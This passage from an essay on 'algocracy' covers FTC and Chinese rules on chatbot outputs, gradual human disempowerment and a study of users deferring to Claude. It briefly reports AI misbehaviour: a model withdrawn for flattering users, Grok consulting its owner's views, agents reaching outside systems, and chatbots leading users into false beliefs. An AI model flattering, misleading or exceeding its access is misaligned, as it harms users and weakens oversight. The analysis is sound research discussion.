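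The argument fits a small country with few specialists better than it fits the United States. The Present Age describes how the Trump administration cut federal agencies off from Anthropic after the company refused a Pentagon demand. A federal judge called this treatment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and the two sides later reached an agreement. Few other governments could put that much pressure on a developer. Where a government can't, the officials who buy a model share responsibility for its values, because the contract may be their best chance to ask for changes.

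### The FTC and "undisclosed ideological objectives"

Governments can also try to influence what chatbots tell the public. On 1 July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, asked for comments on a proposed policy. The FTC (2026) said companies that distort their systems' outputs to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives" could be deceiving consumers.

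The reasoning is that companies market chatbots as tools that give the best answer they can, and customers rely on this, so a company misleads them if it deliberately steers answers towards another goal without telling them. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), honest errors caused by technical limits do not count, but training a model to alter a factual answer to correct "historical injustices", for example, would.

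Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could escape liability if it made clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those that consumers asked for or would expect. A disclosure buried in the terms of service would not be enough. In principle, then, a company could sell an openly socialist or conservative chatbot.

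The policy could also affect chatbots with no ideology. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal exposure among the goals that can count as steering. This might cover a chatbot that declines to say whom to vote for, although an open refusal is much less likely to deceive a voter than a slanted answer.

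There is a good case for some rule of this kind. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) points out that Americans use AI for legal, financial and medical questions, which makes the integrity of AI a consumer protection issue. A duty to disclose would also help voters who cannot tell why a chatbot favours one candidate.

Critics object mainly to who would enforce the proposal. In a joint comment, the EFF (2026), Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future argue that it would violate free speech by making the FTC judge which answers are accurate enough. They also fear that the policy is so vague that officials could use it to put informal pressure on developers. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the proposal misunderstands how companies build AI and what "accurate" means. Developers have to steer a model just to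 make it answer questions helpfully, and many political questions have no single accurate answer.

The fear of pressure is reasonable because officials had already tried to influence how chatbots answer political questions. The Present Age reports that in July 2025 Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the rankings might be consumer fraud. The same month, Trump barred federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality".

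It is less clear whether such pressure has changed any chatbot. The Present Age mentions that Meta advertised its Llama 4 model as having a political lean comparable to Grok's, but that was in April 2025, before the letters and the order. Meta may have expected pressure or had commercial reasons.

The proposal also targets state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC singled out Colorado's AI law, which it thinks could push companies to change correct answers to avoid discrimination claims, and said that obeying such a law would be no defence against a charge of deception. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) thinks the FTC sets out an aggressive theory for regulating AI companies but makes no serious case for overriding state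 law. Colorado had already replaced the law criticised in the order.

Comments closed on 31 July. As of early September, the FTC had not adopted the policy or given a date for doing so, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. A final version would tell companies how the FTC intends to apply existing law, but would not create new legal duties.

### China's approved answers

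China's government goes much further. Since August 2023, its interim rules on generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, tells companies how to test for this. They should keep at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and it should refuse at least 95 percent of a test sample. They should also keep at least 500 that it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it should refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of those, so a company can't comply just by making its chatbot avoid politics.

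Under the FTC's proposal, a company could choose its chatbot's slant as long as it told customers. In China, the state chooses the slant, and the company is responsible for making the model comply. When a Chinese user gets an evasive answer about the Tiananmen Square protests from a private company's chatbot, that answer results from a government decision, so calling this rule by algorithm would understate the officials' responsibility.

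### What nobody fully controls

Developers often can't predict a chatbot's answers, although both governments treat those answers as something developers can control. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Three months later, users found that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering contested questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had searched for what the company or Musk might have said. If this is true, nobody had instructed Grok to look up Musk's views, although an observer would naturally have assumed otherwise.

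The Knight essay compares getting these models to work well with alchemy, because their internal workings remain obscure even though the mathematics is understood. This makes it hard to prove who is to blame. PYMNTS notes that AI systems already give different answers to the same question, and that the FTC has no test to tell an honest mistake from deliberate steering. A developer could therefore pass off a deliberate slant as an accident.

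In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that AI agents "break loose" with desires of their own, and suggests that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm. He says audits of recent incidents, in which agents gained access to outside systems, showed that the agents were carrying out instructions.

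Even if he is right about those incidents, an instruction rarely specifies everything an agent does. Suppose the benefits office tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims, and the agent closes every claim that is missing a document. The agent has followed its instruction, but nobody at the office or the developer chose that method.

The objection that people rule through algorithms is only partly right, since people don't decide every output. But a company can still be responsible for outputs it doesn't control. A drug company can't predict how every patient will react to a medicine, but it can test the drug, warn doctors and withdraw it if patients fall ill. An AI company can likewise be responsible for releasing a model without testing it properly, or for keeping it on sale after learning of a serious fault.

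The benefits office is responsible for choosing where to use the model. It may be unable to explain an answer, but it can keep a human adviser on the telephone and refuse to let the chatbot decide claims. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view of Diella, which the prime minister's own agency built, when it held that officials remain responsible for the powers they hold. The woman with the bad back should therefore be able to complain to the office without first working out whether the error came from the training data, the hidden instructions or the search sources. The office can find that out much more easily than she can, because it has a contract with the developer.

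## Whether separate uses add up to a form of government

The fifth step of the argument about chatbots is that many separate purchases, such as a benefits office's website chatbot or a school's AI tutor, together make a form of government. Columnists who warn of algocracy mostly list examples without explaining how they add up to one. A group of AI researchers makes the best case for this step by explaining how that might happen.

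### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. It starts from the premise that all three serve human interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that relies on clerks and soldiers has to worry that they might refuse an order.

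AI could remove this second reason while leaving elections and markets in place. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from companies that employ few people, and software does most of the work in its offices. Citizens can still vote, but the government loses less by neglecting their schools, and it has fewer officials who could object to a cruel policy. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to bargain with taxpayers.

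Separate uses of AI could add up to a form of government without anyone intending it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI trades better than people do, so its competitors adopt AI too. Later, a company's board overrules its AI's advice and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Other boards would then have a good reason to defer to their AIs.

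Kulveit and colleagues also think changes in one area reinforce changes in the others. If companies pay less in wages, for example, workers lose the power to strike and owners have more money for lobbying. A government that depends on those companies may be slow to regulate them. AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch could also change how much say people expect to have.

Kulveit distrusts reassurances that deal with one area at a time. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he accepts that states can regulate economies, culture can influence states and economic power can shape culture. But each reassurance relies on another system that still needs people, and AI may be weakening that system too.

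The argument gives a mechanism for the fifth step, which a list of examples does not. However, the mechanism operates largely through work and taxes, so it poorly fits some of the uses that worry critics of chatbots. An AI companion, for example, does not reduce the state's need for its user's taxes. The argument is also mostly a forecast, since governments still depend heavily on wages and human staff.

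### Everyone, or everyone except the owners

The most detailed critique, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The critic argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI, which doesn't pursue what people want, or end with a few humans holding power. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the capital. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax the proceeds. The leaders of a few countries and companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control and, if so, agree to stop. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

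If this is right, the result would be closer to oligarchy than to rule by machines, though people with neither capital nor public office might not notice much difference. It would still be algocracy in Danaher's sense if the oligarchs ruled through software.

Replying in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter who appears to be Kulveit argues that someone can hold formal power without real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the king now has little say in how the government uses it. Another commenter objects that English kings did not just lose power gradually, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That is a fair point about the history, and it makes the example look more like a takeover. But the example still shows that an office can keep its title after losing its power, which is the risk for a minister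 who signs whatever the software drafts.

The critic also thinks that people can fix a gradual problem as it emerges, using AI and better information than they have now. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could fail. Institutions come to see human judgment as slow and expensive, so they remove it, and once people can no longer contest decisions, the loss is permanent. Sahoo sets this scenario in an imagined 2049 and proposes a causal chain without measuring it. Whether people can fix the problem seems to depend on how much power they still have over decisions when they notice it.

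*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the possibility that Kulveit and colleagues misjudge how well institutions serve people now. Their argument relies on institutions still being responsive enough to correct mistakes. The Dutch childcare scandal supports this doubt, since the tax authorities had plenty of human staff and still ruined innocent parents. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asks whether a peaceful loss of human power could be good, and compares it to the aristocracy's decline during the industrial revolution. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because aristocrats lost power largely to other people, who gained from having it.

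An objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), bears more directly on chatbots. Jedlička points out that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In practice people protest and organise, and they may do so before the technology arrives because of what they expect it to do. Students in England defeated a grading model in four days. But Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social processes that matter, and a protest achieves little if an institution can no longer do without the system.

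### How a choice becomes hard to undo

An office that adopts a chatbot this year can probably drop it next year. Dropping it after ten years may be much harder, even if the chatbot has not improved.

One reason is that people lose skills they don't use. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the change took only months. If a benefits clerk similarly lost the habit of reading files, switching off the fraud score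 would not restore it.

Staff cuts are harder still to reverse. The workforce of the US Internal Revenue Service fell by about a quarter in the first months of 2025, from roughly 102,000 to 76,000, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog within the agency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI would help the agency collect taxes with fewer people, though AI did not cause the cuts. If it doesn't help, the agency will need years to hire and train replacements. Commonwealth Bank of Australia was much quicker to reverse a plan to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot. In August 2025 it apologised and let the affected staff choose to keep their jobs.

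An institution can also become dependent on one supplier. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation into cloud computing, the renting of computing power and storage. It found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. Some who stayed were no doubt content, so the figure doesn't show how many felt trapped. Chatbots may be easier to replace, because a rival model can usually follow the same plain-language instructions. But an office that has connected a chatbot to its records and tested it on thousands of cases would have to repeat much of that work if it switched.

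Finally, governments can change rules to accommodate the systems. Britain inherited the GDPR's rules, which barred organisations from making significant decisions solely by automated means, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed these rules. Organisations, including government departments, can now generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, though stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. People can still contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene. Reversing the change would take another act of parliament. To measure its effect, researchers would need to count fully automated decisions before and after the change.

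### Handing judgment to a chatbot

These examples concern institutions, but the claim about chatbots also depends on how often individuals hand over their judgment. The largest study of this, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Its two lead authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

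To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and report patterns. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk. The man who is quarrelling with his sister could face all three. He might come to believe something false, such as that she is plotting against him. He might let the chatbot judge whether she is a bad person. Or he might send her messages exactly as the chatbot wrote them.

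Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency varied greatly by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

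The researchers also looked for signs that these risks had led to harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

Problems that occur in a small share of conversations can still be numerous when many people use a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs. The same calculation gives 48,000 in which a user shows signs of having adopted a false belief and 18,000 in which a user shows signs of having taken an action they would not endorse.

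The number of people involved is harder to estimate. At 76,000 a day, there would be nearly 28 million such conversations in a year. They could involve anywhere from 76,000 people, if the same people had one every day, to nearly 28 million, if nobody had more than one. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it cannot narrow this range. If the risk were spread evenly, someone who has 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53 percent chance of at least one severe case, but the risk is higher for some subjects and among vulnerable users.

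The rates are also uncertain. On a four-level scale, Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but a difference of one level can still mean rating a moderate case as severe. Severe cases are so rare that even a few such mistakes can noticeably change their total. The sample came from one company's users in one week, and other chatbots may attract different people or flatter them more.

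The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose, especially from about June 2025. People may have been deferring to chatbots more or become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a concern if companies train models on such ratings. They were much less positive when the conversation showed that they had acted against their own values.

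Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since a patient can sensibly defer to a doctor. Their figures also do not show that anyone is governing anyone else. Most of the decisions people handed over concerned their private lives, especially their relationships, and the man who asks about his sister can stop whenever he likes.

But she has no say in what the chatbot writes to her. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explores such side effects in a simple computer simulation with an AI assistant, the user it helps and a bystander. When the assistant worked out the user's goal and helped achieve it, the bystander lost power over what happened in 96 percent of the simulated settings. When it instead tried to give the user as many options as possible, the figure fell to 27 percent. The simulation shows why many uses that each help one person might not help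 people as a whole, though it can't show how often this happens in real life.

### The case against a single regime

The systems that critics list have different owners with different aims. Albania's government says it wants cleaner procurement, Kazakhstan's religious authorities want Muslims to get approved answers, and the makers of AI companions want subscribers. If they all succeeded, nobody would be in charge of the result. Two chatbots can even push people in opposite directions, as they did when researchers made the chatbots choose candidates for Congress and other offices.

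Adoption is also uneven. A single town may have a school that blocks chatbots, a council that uses one to summarise meetings and a church whose pastor refuses to use them. Jedlička expects differences between political systems to persist, which would make it less likely that all countries follow the same path. People can also leave many of these settings, though a benefits claimant can't.

Institutions have also withdrawn or changed systems that failed, whereas an established regime would not usually give up power so easily. Courts helped to end Robodebt, public anger ended England's grading model, complaints led the makers of the Father Justin chatbot to stop presenting it as a priest, and New York's new mayor said he would scrap the city's chatbot.

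Defenders of the fifth step can reply that these were easy cases. England still had its teachers' grades, and Australia still had a law that required proof of income. If the teachers had stopped grading years before, the government would have had nothing to replace the model with. The list of withdrawals is also a biased sample, because it omits systems that work badly without anyone noticing. Even Robodebt lasted for years despite repeated warnings.

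A society can be bureaucratic without having one giant bureaucracy. Tax offices, hospitals and universities pursue different aims, yet together their forms and procedures shape much of what people can do. Algorithms could shape a society in the same way, which would fit the scholarly sense of "algocracy". The word would then describe the way many institutions operate, without implying that they had become a single government. Gradual disempowerment does not require a single government either, since people could lose influence over many institutions that have no common aim.

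### What a regime would need

To be a form of government, these systems would need some coordination, a way to enforce their outputs, and people who have no alternative to them. A technology can be widely used without any of these, as calculators are.

Separate uses of chatbots could become coordinated without anyone planning it. If most public offices bought the same model, its values and mistakes would turn up in all of those offices, a worry known as normative centralization. Purchasing records can show how many offices rely on one supplier. Researchers can also put the same case to the chatbots of ten agencies and see whether they all make the same mistake. This would be better evidence of common direction than the number of users, because ten million people could use chatbots and get conflicting answers.

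Enforcement shows in what happens to people who ignore a system's output, as when a delivery driver loses wages for doing so. Where enforcement exists today, it comes from an institution that already had power over people. Agencies could publish how often their staff overrule a system and how often appeals succeed.

The lack of alternatives is also fairly easy to measure. Researchers can count the offices that have closed their counters, time how long it takes to reach a human, and check whether people who avoid the chatbot get worse service. An institution could test whether it can still manage without the system by switching it off for a day and seeing if staff can decide cases properly, even if slowly.

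It is much harder to observe whether deference spreads from one part of life to another. Someone who lets a chatbot run her love life may or may not be more willing to let it choose her representatives or to accept a benefits decision without asking for reasons. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record their decisions both in and outside the chat.
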